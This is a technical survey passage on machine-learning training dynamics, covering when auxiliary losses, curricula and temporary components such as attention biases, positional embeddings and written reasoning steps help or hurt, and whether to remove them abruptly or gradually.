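All this concerns one abstract task and models hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In related work, *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) used far smaller transformers, with at most about 400,000 parameters, and trained them on piano music, then poetry, then prose. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, remained 5.5% lower than that of models trained only on prose, even after both had stopped improving.

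### What an average loss can hide

A language model's loss is an average over every token, and most tokens require no chain of reasoning. If an early stage lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by 0.0005. The two best training settings in Shinnick and colleagues' search differed in loss by 0.0006, so ordinary changes in learning rate would hide an effect of this size. The effect could still determine whether the model answers a certain kind of question correctly.

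Two models that predict text equally well can also work differently internally and respond differently to further training. The stack models showed their advantage only after training on questions.

Harm can go unnoticed for the same reasons. The queue models had a normal loss on web text, so a researcher who checked only that would have concluded that the early stage had done no damage. An equal loss is therefore weak evidence that a temporary signal has left no lasting benefit or harm. This also limits what sceptics can infer from experiments such as those on image order, which compared finished networks by overall accuracy.

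### When two skills share a circuit

The order of training can also affect how easily engineers can later change one skill without disturbing another. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks. Each input contains four five-letter strings, each followed by an answer, and then a fifth string. The answer is always the string's first letter in one task and its last letter in the other. The network has to infer the task from the four examples.

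One group of 100 networks was trained on equal numbers of both tasks throughout. For another 100, 90% of the early examples were copy-last, and that share fell gradually to 50%, where it stayed for the final 30 of 120 epochs. All 100 networks with the uneven start learned to solve new examples of both tasks, compared with 22 of those trained on equal numbers throughout. The other 78 memorised the training examples and, on new ones, guessed between the first and last letters.

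To find out how the successful networks worked, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second attention layer by replacing its output with its average. In networks trained on equal shares, accuracy fell to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, so both tasks relied on that layer. In networks with the uneven start, accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last. These networks had largely separate circuits for the two tasks, with some overlap.

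They then trained the successful networks to refuse one task, by answering with a special symbol, and keep performing the other. This resembles safety training, in which engineers want a language model to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The networks trained on equal shares at first refused both tasks and only later recovered the one they were supposed to keep. Networks that started with uneven shares rarely refused the wrong task. The refusals used the components that already performed the original task, so when both tasks shared a circuit, the network began to refuse both.

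Networks trained on a constant 85:15 mixture also learned both tasks, though more slowly, and refused the wrong task less often than networks trained on equal shares. The separation therefore seems to come from learning one task before the other, and changing the mixture during training is only one way to cause that.

In a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues found a harmful trace that ordinary use of the model would not have revealed. They trained four-layer transformers on short profiles of imaginary people. The profiles were meant to follow five rules, such as that anyone named Alice must be a builder, but some of the training sentences broke them. The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% over 800 epochs for one group of models and fell from 80% to 5% for another. The researchers then trained every model for 200 epochs on sentences that broke no rules.

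The models whose data had become cleaner followed the rules better than the other group before this final stage, as one would expect from their most recent examples, but worse after it. Both groups almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. But when a prompt mentioned Alice and asked for her job, the models that had started with mostly rule-breaking data gave more probability to forbidden answers. They did about as badly as models that had seen 80% rule-breaking sentences for all 800 epochs, while the models that had started with clean data did about as well as those that had seen only 5%.

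These models are tiny, with only 1,200 training sentences and five rules. The final stage was only a quarter as long as the first, so more clean data might have closed the gap.

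## When an auxiliary objective stops helping

An auxiliary objective can speed up early training but hinder later training. In the earlier one-parameter example, the extra loss first moved θ towards the right answer and then held it beyond that answer. Researchers often decide when to remove an auxiliary objective by comparing the directions in which the main and auxiliary losses push the parameters.

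### The angle between two gradients

Let g_main and g_aux be the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses. A step of gradient descent on the combined loss moves the parameters by −η (g_main + w g_aux). If the step is small, the main loss falls by about

η (|g_main|² + w g_main·g_aux)

The first term is the progress from training on the main loss alone. The second is positive if the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and w = 0.5. Then progress divided by η is 1.3 when the cosine of the angle is 0.6, 1 when it is 0, and 0.75 when it is −0.5.

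The effect also depends on the lengths of the two gradients. A cosine of −0.5 between them can merely slow training early on, when the main gradient is large. Late in training, the main gradient may have shrunk to 0.1 while the auxiliary gradient is still 1. With an auxiliary weight of 0.5, progress at the same cosine is then 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015, so each step raises the main loss.

A positive cosine between the auxiliary and main gradients is weaker evidence that the auxiliary loss helps than it seems. If the cosine is 0.6 and the auxiliary gradient is half as long as the main one, the combined step is 1.36 times as long as a step along the main gradient alone, but it makes only 1.3 times the progress on the main loss. For a given step length, following the main gradient lowers the main loss fastest, so by this measure raising the learning rate would work at least as well. To be worth having,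 an auxiliary loss must help in another way, such as by making a noisy gradient estimate more reliable or leading to a region where later steps achieve more.

For the same reason, a negative cosine does not prove that an auxiliary objective is harmful. Suppose the two-valley loss is tilted to make the right-hand valley better, (θ² − 1)² − 0.2θ, and training starts at θ = −0.1. The main gradient is about 0.2 and the auxiliary gradient is −1, so they point in opposite directions. One step on their sum with learning rate 0.1 raises the main loss by about 0.003, but it also carries θ over the hill into the right-hand valley, whose minimum is about 0.4 lower than the left-hand one. If an engineer removed the auxiliary signal because of its negative cosine, θ would descend into the left-hand valley instead.

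The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most large networks train with optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each parameter and so change the relevant angle.

### Aligning an image generator with a recognition network

Researchers have studied this question most closely in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. A diffusion transformer learns to remove noise by training on images with noise added. To do this, it has to form an internal representation of what each image contains, which takes a long time.

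Representation alignment, or REPA, borrows a representation from an image encoder called DINOv2, which has already finished training and stays frozen. The encoder receives the clean image and produces a list of numbers yₙ for each of N patches. The diffusion transformer receives the noisy image, and a small extra network g translates its intermediate state hₙ for each patch into the encoder's format. The auxiliary loss is

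L_align = −(1/N) Σ cos(yₙ, g(hₙ))

The auxiliary loss is lowest when the translated states point in the same directions as the encoder's outputs. The finished generator runs without the encoder or g.

In *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested when to remove this alignment loss, which they weighted at 0.5. Their largest model had 675 million parameters and trained on ImageNet photographs. They scored its images by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower score is better. After 200,000 steps, FID was 24.3 without alignment and 10.7 with it. Removing the loss after 100,000 steps gave worse images than leaving it on, but removing it after 400,000 steps gave better ones.

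To explain this, they measured the cosine between the two gradients in the transformer's eighth block, where REPA applies the loss. They describe the gradients as agreeing until about 200,000 steps, being nearly perpendicular until 400,000, and conflicting after that. The table shows the range of their measurements over five low noise levels, at which the generator adds fine detail.

| Training steps | Lowest cosine | Highest cosine |
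|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.069 |
| 200,000 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| 300,000 | −0.032 | −0.004 |
| 400,000 | −0.124 | 0.023 |
| 500,000 | −0.041 | 0.035 |
| 600,000 | −0.119 | 0.065 |
| 4 million | −0.494 | −0.128 |

The trend is downward, but the conflict is clear only at 4 million steps. Between 400,000 and 600,000 steps the signs are mixed, and each value comes from only 960 images, so these numbers don't clearly show a turning point at 400,000.

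The gradients also agree only weakly early in training. If they had equal lengths, alignment at 100,000 steps would add at most 3.5% to the progress made in each step, and at 4 million it would take away between 6% and 25%. At higher noise levels, the cosines for an extended version of the loss also stayed below 0.1. A gain of a few per cent per step can hardly explain why FID fell by more than half. Most of the early benefit probably comes from what the generator can learn once it has the borrowed features.

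### How much early stopping gains

Wang, Zhao and colleagues used these findings to design a training method called HASTE. It adds a second auxiliary loss, which trains the generator to copy the encoder's attention patterns, and later removes both losses at the same time. For the larger models, it removes them after 250,000 steps.

HASTE reached an FID of 8.39 after 50 epochs, while the same model without any alignment reached 8.61 after 1,400. But HASTE removed its auxiliary losses at 250,000 steps, which is 50 epochs, so this 28-fold speedup comes from using the losses and doesn't measure the benefit of stopping them.

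With guidance, which pushes generated images more strongly towards the requested class, HASTE reached a score of 1.42 after 500 epochs, and REPA with alignment always on reached the same score after 800. HASTE's final model was therefore no better, but it took three eighths less training. Some of that saving may come from the attention loss.

A cleaner comparison keeps both auxiliary losses and changes only when they end. These scores are without guidance.

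| Parameters | Total steps | FID, losses always on | FID, losses removed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 400,000 | 21.3 | 19.6 (removed at 100,000) |
| 458 million | 400,000 | 8.9 | 7.9 (at 250,000) |
| 675 million | 400,000 | 5.5 | 7.3 (at 250,000) |
| 675 million | 500,000 | 8.1 | 5.3 (at 250,000), 7.4 (at 400,000) |

In the largest model, removing the auxiliary objective early looked harmful at 400,000 steps but helpful at 500,000. Between those steps, the score with the objective always on worsened by 2.6 points, almost as much as early removal's final 2.8-point advantage. Single scores from this model are therefore weak evidence, although early removal also gave better results in the two smaller models.

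Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found a similar gain in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*. They aligned a generator of the smallest size for either 250,000 or all 400,000 steps. Stopping early lowered FID from 20.86 to 19.32, and from 20.40 to 18.83 when they aligned a different block. Both gains are barely above 1.5, roughly the level below which they consider differences too small to separate from chance. The gain from stopping early seems real but modest, and much smaller than the gain from using the signal at all.

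### Why the encoder's help runs out

Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to a capacity mismatch. An encoder trained for recognition discards fine texture because it can recognize a dog without the details of its fur, but a generator has to reproduce those details. Early in training, the generator can't yet place the dog in the image, so the encoder's features help. Later, they argue, matching those features leaves the generator less freedom to represent detail.

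They tested this by filtering fine detail out of the images before showing them to the encoder. During 200,000 training steps, a generator aligned with this encoder improved almost as quickly as one aligned normally, so fine detail contributes little to the early benefit. This supports the account of why alignment helps. But the test ended before the supposed conflict begins, so it doesn't show whether missing detail makes alignment harmful later.

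Newer experiments help clarify what the generator learns from the encoder. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* describes it as global context, which could mean the kind of object in the picture or the layout of the scene. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) reports that changing REPA to preserve more of the features' spatial arrangement sped up training in every test across 27 encoders. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) reports that when parts of the encoder's output were aligned separately, most of REPA's gain came from the part that varies between patches of the same image. These results favour layout, which is consistent with the filtering test, since a blurred photograph still shows where the large objects are.

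Wang, Chen and colleagues tested which of an encoder's features a generator lacks when it is trained without alignment. They isolated what each encoder layer adds to the one below, then measured how much of that addition a linear formula could recover from the generator's internal state. After 400,000 training steps, the formula recovered about a fifth of the simpler features that the third layer adds, but less than a twentieth of the most abstract features, which the ninth and twelfth layers add.

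They then made 14 short training runs, each aligning one encoder layer with one block of the generator, and checked which measurements predicted the improvement in FID. The share of the features that the generator lacked had a rank correlation of up to 0.92 with the improvement, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The cosine between the two losses' gradients had a correlation of −0.91 at 10,000 steps and −0.93 at 30,000. Runs in which the losses agreed most benefited least, because the gradients agree where the main objective already has the same effect. The cosine may still help to decide when to stop using an auxiliary objective, but it is a poor guide to whether to add one.

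Their own stopping rule tracks the distance between the generator's features and the encoder's, rather than the angle, and phases out the loss once that distance stops shrinking. On ImageNet, the phase-out began at 104,000 steps and was complete by 154,000. This saved computing time, but the final FID of 18.02 was slightly worse than the 17.85 they got when they chose by hand to phase out the loss between 200,000 and 250,000 steps.

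Some of the gain from the alignment loss remained after the loss was removed. In a run that used the loss until step 250,000, the missing share of the top layer's contribution fell from 0.92 to 0.44 by step 200,000. It had risen to 0.64 by step 400,000, so nearly three fifths of the gain remained.

The best layer for an auxiliary loss can also change during training. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) describes moving the alignment loss from layer 13 to layer 9 in stages over the first 50,000 steps. Moving it the other way gave significantly worse results. An auxiliary loss that has stopped helping in one layer may still help in an earlier one.

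### Suppressing an attention pattern

The same reversal appeared earlier in a language model. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, in which some attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These links normally appear quite suddenly, between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the model's performance on difficult grammar improves soon afterwards. The researchers added a loss term that either rewarded or penalised attention between related words. The table shows averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps.

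| Grammatical attention | Loss on missing words | Score on a grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Rewarding grammatical attention lowered the loss early in training but left the model much worse later. This kind of attention is useful, so a researcher who watched only early training would have judged the auxiliary objective a success.

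Briefly penalising the pattern gave a slightly better model than not penalising it. Chen and colleagues propose that grammatical attention competes with another way of using the surrounding words, and that a short delay lets the model learn both. The evidence for a lasting benefit is weak. They chose to apply the penalty for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, but the margin was only 0.02, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

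The timing of the removal mattered more. With the penalty on, the loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, apparently as the model learned the competing method. Models whose penalty ended during this change did worst on every measure. Ending it later did less damage, but the sudden rise in grammatical attention never occurred. Removing a signal slightly too late could therefore do more harm than removing it much too late, at least when the slightly late removal falls during a rapid change in the network.

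### Dropout, distillation and auxiliary classifiers

Three older techniques show how much the right moment depends on what the signal does.

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Engineers usually keep it on throughout training to stop a network from memorising its data. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), Zhuang Liu, Zhiqiu Xu and colleagues used it only at the beginning, in networks too small to memorise their data. These networks ended with a lower training loss than networks trained without dropout. The researchers found that early in training, dropout made the gradients from different batches more consistent and brought them closer to the gradient over the whole dataset, but later it had the opposite effect. Here a temporary signal helps by reducing gradient noise, which the first-order formula leaves out because it treats the main gradient as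 known.

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan (2019) found a reversal like the one in image generators. They used distillation to train small image classifiers, the students, to match both the correct labels and the outputs of a larger teacher network. Copying the teacher helped at first but hurt accuracy late in training, and students did better when they finished on the labels alone. Cho and Hariharan also attribute the reversal to a capacity mismatch, in which the student is too small to satisfy both losses and so matches the teacher at the expense of the labels. The image generator has the opposite mismatch, because it has to represent detail that its teacher discards.

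An auxiliary classifier is an extra output layer attached partway up a network. Designers of early deep image classifiers added them to give the lower layers a stronger gradient, which should matter most early in training. Christian Szegedy and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced Inception-v3. Networks with and without the extra classifiers learned at almost the same rate until both were quite accurate, and those with the classifiers pulled slightly ahead only near the end. Removing the lower of the two classifiers did not reduce final accuracy. The researchers concluded that the classifiers worked as regularisers. If so, dropping one after early training would have removed it just before it became useful.

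### Extra losses in large language models

A close relative of the auxiliary classifier has since proved useful early in the training of a very different kind of network, the mixture of experts, which many large language models use. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Mitigate Silent Expert Death in Ultra-Sparse MoE*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 768 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. In the lowest of these layers, the experts' weights shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size. Switching off all the selectable experts in an affected layer barely changed the model's performance, and the problem had not shown up in the training loss.

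Changing the optimiser kept the weights from shrinking, but the model did no better on tests. Jin and colleagues think the layers above had learned to work without the low experts, which then received almost no gradient. To fix this, they attach an extra next-token prediction loss to the first expert layer. The higher layers can't reduce this loss, so training has to make the low experts useful.

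In a model with 180 billion parameters, the researchers applied the extra loss for 4,000 of 135,000 steps, or 3% of training. The finished model scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 4.8 points higher on the harder MMLU-Pro. This is a useful, lasting effect at a realistic scale, but it comes from a single experiment at that size, in a design that the researchers made unusually sparse to expose the problem.

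Other extra losses in large models stay on for longer. *DeepSeek-V4* describes keeping a loss for predicting tokens beyond the next one until the end of training, and lowering its weight once the learning rate began to fall. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives results with and without this loss for an earlier generation. Adding the loss to a test model with 15.7 billion parameters left the loss on ordinary text unchanged but raised the GSM8K score from 25.4 to 31.4. In a model with 229 billion parameters, GSM8K rose from 72.3 to 74.0, while MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. The engineers discarded the extra prediction module before testing, so the gains came from the rest of the model.

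Removing the multi-token prediction loss completely can make a model slower to use. A model that can predict several tokens ahead can generate text faster by drafting its own text and then checking the draft. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, trained small models to predict several tokens at first and only the next one by the end. These models became better at next-token prediction than models trained in the opposite order, but they lost the gain in speed.

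Balance losses are a different case because they serve the hardware as well as the model. They penalise a router for sending too many tokens to the same experts, since an overloaded expert slows down the whole system, but they can also conflict with the main objective. For models with a billion parameters, the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a validation loss of 2.258 with a balance loss on every sequence, and 2.253 with a method that needs no extra loss. That method adds a bias to each expert's score, and after each step it raises the bias if the expert received too few tokens and lowers it if the expert received too many. These adjustments add no gradient that could conflict with the main objective's.

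Several developers now combine a balance loss with the bias. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) compares six recent open models, of which three use a balance loss and two of those also use the bias. DeepSeek-V4's balance loss has a weight of only 0.0001. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes temporary adjustments to the bias. They are 0.001 per step during warm-up and then shrink gradually to zero, because the engineers thought that constant corrections do harm once the router has settled.

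After pretraining, a balance loss can start to hurt performance. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), a model adapted to new tasks scored an average of 68.5% with no balance loss, 68.1% with a loss weight of 0.0001, 64.6% at 0.01 and 58.6% at 0.1.

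## Whether the signal can be cut off at once or must fade

Engineers must decide how quickly to withdraw a temporary signal, as well as when. An image generator can keep improving after its alignment loss is removed in a single step, but a small transformer lost most of its accuracy when researchers switched off a built-in bias just as abruptly. The usual argument for fading a signal comes from numerical mathematics, and it explains some of these results better than others.

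### Following a moving solution

A continuation method solves a hard problem by starting with an easy version and slowly changing it into the hard one. Each solution is the starting point for the next version. Chemists use such methods to find the shapes of molecules. They first solve a smoothed version of the problem, then gradually reduce the smoothing.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, proposed that a curriculum can work in the same way. In their definition, every example has a weight that never falls during training. Easy examples have most of the weight at first, the variety of the data keeps increasing, and all the weights are equal by the end. They note that continuation methods do not guarantee the best solution.

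Some of their own curricula changed abruptly. In one experiment, a network learned to classify shapes as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched abruptly to the full range of shapes. Results were best when the network spent the first 128 of up to 256 epochs on the easy shapes. A network trained on a mix of both sets did worse, so the extra examples alone could not explain the gain.

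The argument for a gradual change depends on how far the solution moves when the signal changes. Let L(θ, g) be the training loss when the signal has strength g, and suppose the parameters have settled at a minimum θ*(g), where the gradient is zero. A small change dg in the signal changes the gradient at that point by A dg, where A is the rate at which the gradient changes with g. If the parameters then move by dθ, the gradient changes by a further H dθ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the loss. The gradient has to be zero again at the new minimum, so

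H dθ + A dg = 0, which gives dθ*/dg = −H⁻¹A

The minimum moves far if the signal strongly affects the gradient or if the valley is shallow. The formula assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction. If the valley flattens out and disappears as g changes, even a very slow fade cannot keep the model in it.

To see how a jump can leave the basin, suppose the signal slides the two-valley loss sideways:

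L(θ, g) = ((θ − 1.5g)² − 1)²

At g = 1 the valleys are at 0.5 and 2.5, and at g = 0 they are at −1 and +1, with a hill at 0. Suppose θ has settled at 0.5. If g drops to zero at once, θ is to the right of the hill, so it ends at +1. If g falls slowly, the left-hand valley moves from 0.5 to −1 and θ moves with it. In the formula for the valley's speed, H is 8 and A is −12, so dθ*/dg is 1.5.

The signal can also fade in steps. In this example, θ stays in the left-hand valley if no single drop in g exceeds two thirds and θ has time to settle after each one, so two drops of one half are enough. A fade isn't always better than a sudden cutoff, because it keeps θ in the same valley when the cutoff might have moved it to a deeper one.

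### Switching off an attention bias

Yang and colleagues directly compared fades with hard switches. In their transformers, the attention score between positions i and j is

score = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + g B(i − j)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors of length d computed from the contents of the two positions, B is a learned table of biases for different distances, and g is the gate. A distance bias can help in the associative-recall task because each value comes directly after its key.

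The transformers also had a second gated bias, based on token content, but it made little difference. Switching it off in finished models lowered accuracy only from 0.794 to 0.791.

The table shows accuracy with the bias off for the two-layer, 35,000-parameter models after 3,600 training steps, averaged over three or five random seeds.

| Training | Accuracy with the bias off |
|---|---|
| Gate at 0.5, faded to zero between steps 600 and 1,050 | 0.734 |
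| Gate faded steadily from 0.5 to zero over the whole run | 0.617 |
| Gate at 0.5, hard switch to zero at step 1,050 | 0.293 |
| Gate at 0.5, hard switch to zero at step 600 | 0.097 |
| Gate free to settle at any value | 0.095 |
| Free gate, then 2,550 more steps without the bias | 0.178 |
| Gate at 0.5 throughout | 0.114 |
| No bias at any time | 0.091 |

The fairest comparison for the fade is the hard switch at step 1,050. Both groups had the gate at 0.5 for the first 600 steps and at zero for the last 2,550. They differed only in the 450 steps between, when the fade group lowered the gate gradually and the hard-switch group kept it at 0.5. The fade raised final accuracy by 0.44 on average, though results after the hard switch varied widely between seeds.

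The exact timing of the fade mattered little, with accuracy between 0.734 and 0.754 when it began anywhere from step 400 to step 800. Straight-line, cosine and convex fades all gave between 0.749 and 0.764, while lowering the gate in two abrupt steps gave only 0.212. A concave fade, which starts slowly and ends quickly, gave unreliable results. Yang and colleagues also tried randomly dropping the bias during training, and a loss that combined training with and without it, but neither worked as well as the fade.

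The free-gate models scored 0.772 with the bias on. After 2,550 more steps without it, they still scored 0.619 when the researchers turned it back on, which means much of the original solution had survived. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bias had been doing the retrieval, so once it was off, the gradient did little to move the models towards a circuit that could replace it.

The researchers use the tracking formula to explain why the fade works, but they did not measure H or A, and the timing of circuit formation doesn't fit the explanation well. The fade ended at step 1,050, but the two signs of a working circuit were first seen at steps 1,200 and 1,500. Because the researchers inspected the runs only every 300 steps, the first sign may have appeared before the fade ended, but the second came later. If the model had followed a working solution until g = 0, the circuit should have been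 in place when the fade ended. The fade may instead have brought the model to a point from which gradient descent could form the circuit.

However, a long period without the bias was not essential. Models trained with the steady fade still scored 0.617, even though the bias reached zero only at the end of training.

### What the constant-bias runs imply

Yang and colleagues argue that the bias helps a retrieval circuit form, and that fading the bias then lets the circuit work without it. If so, a model whose gate stays at 0.5 should learn the task and do well with the bias on. The constant-bias models scored only 0.164 in the researchers' "normal" evaluation.

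This evaluation sets the gate to its untrained value, which Yang and colleagues do not state. If the value is 0.5, the models failed under the conditions they were trained in. A further 3,000 steps at 0.5 would then have produced no working circuit, so the fade that began at step 600 probably had none to preserve. The benefit would have to come from training at smaller gate values. It would also be hard to explain why a gate of 0.5 prevents learning, because the table B is learned, and doubling its entries would produce the same bias as a gate of 1.

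If the untrained gate value is far from 0.5, the constant-bias models' score of 0.164 shows only that they did badly with a bias of unfamiliar strength. The steady-fade results give some reason to think the value is far from 0.5. Those models scored 0.792 at the untrained value and 0.617 at zero, although their gate had been at 0.5 only at the start. These scores are easier to explain if the untrained value is small and the gate passed through it late in training. Testing the constant-bias models with the gate at 0.5 would show whether they had learned the task, and testing the other models at step 600 would show whether a circuit existed before the fade.

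The results also come from very small models. Yang and colleagues found that fading gave nearly the same benefit in a four-layer transformer with 265,000 parameters, but even that model is about 2,500 times smaller than the largest image generator in the alignment experiments.

Fading the bias also worked on a second retrieval task, in which the model must predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Accuracy with the bias off ranged from 0.830 to 0.969, depending on how often tokens repeated.

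A model can become dependent on a bias that it did not need. Models can learn to infer a linear function from examples almost as well without the bias, but the free-gate models' error on this task rose from 0.066 to 0.130 when the researchers switched it off.

### Removing written reasoning steps

Language models often solve problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) uses these steps as a temporary signal. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then delete the steps from the training examples, one token at a time from the left, until the model has to give the answer immediately.

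After the written steps were gradually removed from its training, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. When trained without written steps from the start, it got none of these problems right and only 29% of those with four-digit numbers. The benefit was smaller on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 51% correctly after gradual removal, compared with 38% when trained without written steps from the start and 68% when it wrote out the steps.

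For seven-digit numbers, the method worked when the researchers removed eight tokens per epoch but failed when they removed 16. The faster schedule still removed tokens one at a time, so it failed because it removed them too quickly, not because it removed too many at once.

Some of the trouble came from the optimiser. AdamW scales its updates using running averages of past gradients, which become outdated when the loss changes suddenly. Deng and colleagues cleared these averages after every deletion. Without this reset, accuracy fell to zero and did not recover. Accuracy also failed to recover when they left out a smoothing method that removes extra tokens ahead of schedule about 2% of the time. These comparisons are weak evidence for either measure, because when two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. But Yang and colleagues also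 used AdamW, so outdated averages may have contributed to the damage from their hard switches.

Larger cuts can work. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, removing eight tokens at once every epoch. It reached 100% accuracy, while direct training gave less than 1%, even with 12 layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a slower schedule for other algorithmic tasks, which removes 16 tokens at a time, and later eight, and trains for 16 epochs at each stage.

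Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, made even larger cuts when training transformers on parity. Their written steps form a tree in which the model multiplies pairs of relevant bits, then pairs of the results, and so on. Sixteen relevant bits give 15 products. The first cut hides eight of them, the second four more, and the third two more, leaving only the final answer. The loss jumped after each cut but soon returned to nearly zero, and the four-layer transformer ended with 100% accuracy.

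Each cut required one more layer to compute one more level of the tree, which the transformer was ready to learn. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can learn parity this way from a number of examples polynomial in the input length. But they designed the transformer around the tree, with fixed connections that assign a level to each layer. Their algorithm also rounds the attention weights after every step, so later training doesn't change the layers that have already learned their level.

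A slow schedule also can't make up for a lack of layers. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) examined a model trained to reason without writing its steps, and found that it computed the intermediate results in successive layers. On five-step problems, it ran out of layers before the last two steps.

These experiments show that gradual removal can work, but not that it is necessary. None of them includes a model that learns with all the written steps, has them removed all at once and then trains for just as long.

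### Larger models that lose a component

Larger language models can sometimes lose a built-in component all at once. Most of them represent word order with rotary positional embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed these embeddings so that a model could handle longer texts than it had seen in training. They trained a 494-million-parameter model on about 14 billion tokens, removed the embeddings from every layer at once, and trained it on 2 billion more.

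| When the embeddings were removed | Perplexity after 16 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8 billion tokens | 22.42 |
| After 14 billion tokens | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

The late hard switch barely hurt performance. The method also worked on existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 120 billion parameters. Removing its main positional encoding raised the loss by about 0.12, but the loss soon recovered.

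A likely reason is that language models can learn reasonably well without these embeddings. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives the model some information about order, so the main objective still provides a useful gradient after the switch. In Yang and colleagues' recall task, by contrast, models without the bias learned almost nothing, so a model that loses the bias suddenly may have little to guide its recovery.

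The learning rate after the switch also matters. Gelberg and colleagues removed the embeddings from a 360-million-parameter model and continued training at a rate of 0.001. Training became unstable and ended with a loss of 6.33. Normalising the vectors q and k prevented the instability and lowered the final loss to 2.50. At a rate of 0.0003, the model reached 2.53 without normalisation. A hard switch can therefore fail because the next training steps are too large.

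Removing layer normalisation gives clearer evidence that one large cut can do damage that smaller cuts avoid. Layer normalisation rescales the activations at each position by their standard deviation. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in a trained GPT-2 Small. Changing every layer at once broke the model permanently, and its loss was either far above 20 or not a valid number. When he changed a few layers at a time and trained the model between changes, the best version reached a loss of 3.000, against 2.966 for a similarly trained model that kept its normalisation.

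*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes using a single gate to fade out all the internal normalisation layers together, which gave losses in the same range as removing them in sequence. Several small cuts or a gradual fade can therefore work where one large cut fails, as in the sliding-valley example. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that longer training did not close the small remaining gap in loss.

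Aquino-Michaels found that it can be better to wait until the model has learned the task before starting to remove the aid. When he faded the aid for reading from memory over the last 30% of training, 12 of 16 networks solved the task without it, compared with 13 of 16 networks that kept it. The fade caused one additional failure, in a network that was only starting to learn the task as the aid disappeared. When he waited to start the fade until each network reached 80% accuracy, 13 of 16 succeeded, and those 13 averaged 99.6% with the aid gone. He did not test cutting the aid off at once and then training further, so the experiment doesn't show that the fade was necessary.

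### Extra losses and built-in components

These differences may arise because removing an extra loss does not immediately change what the model computes, whereas removing a component does. If the training loss is L_main(θ) + w L_aux(θ), setting w to zero leaves the outputs and the main loss unchanged, and small enough gradient steps can then lower the main loss. But if the model uses a component scaled by a gate g, setting g to zero changes the main loss from L(θ, g) to L(θ, 0) before any parameter is updated. Training then has to continue from a damaged model, and the gradient may be little help in repairing it.

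This would explain why engineers can abruptly stop aligning an image generator with an encoder, since the generator never uses the encoder to produce an image. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes a similar case in language models, where an auxiliary decoder trains internal states to match written reasoning steps. After training, the model runs without the decoder. Changing the training data doesn't immediately alter the model's outputs either, which fits the finding that training could switch abruptly from simple shapes to the full range. Written reasoning steps and hints are more like built-in components, because the model uses them to work out its answer.

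Bai and colleagues come close to comparing the two kinds of signal on the same task. They trained their two-layer transformer without written steps but added a loss for predicting the running sum in long multiplication. The model reached 99% accuracy, almost as high as with gradual removal of the written steps. The answer did not depend on the small extra output units that predicted the sum, so removing them could not change it. But the extra loss stayed on during training, and the researchers did not test removing either signal early.

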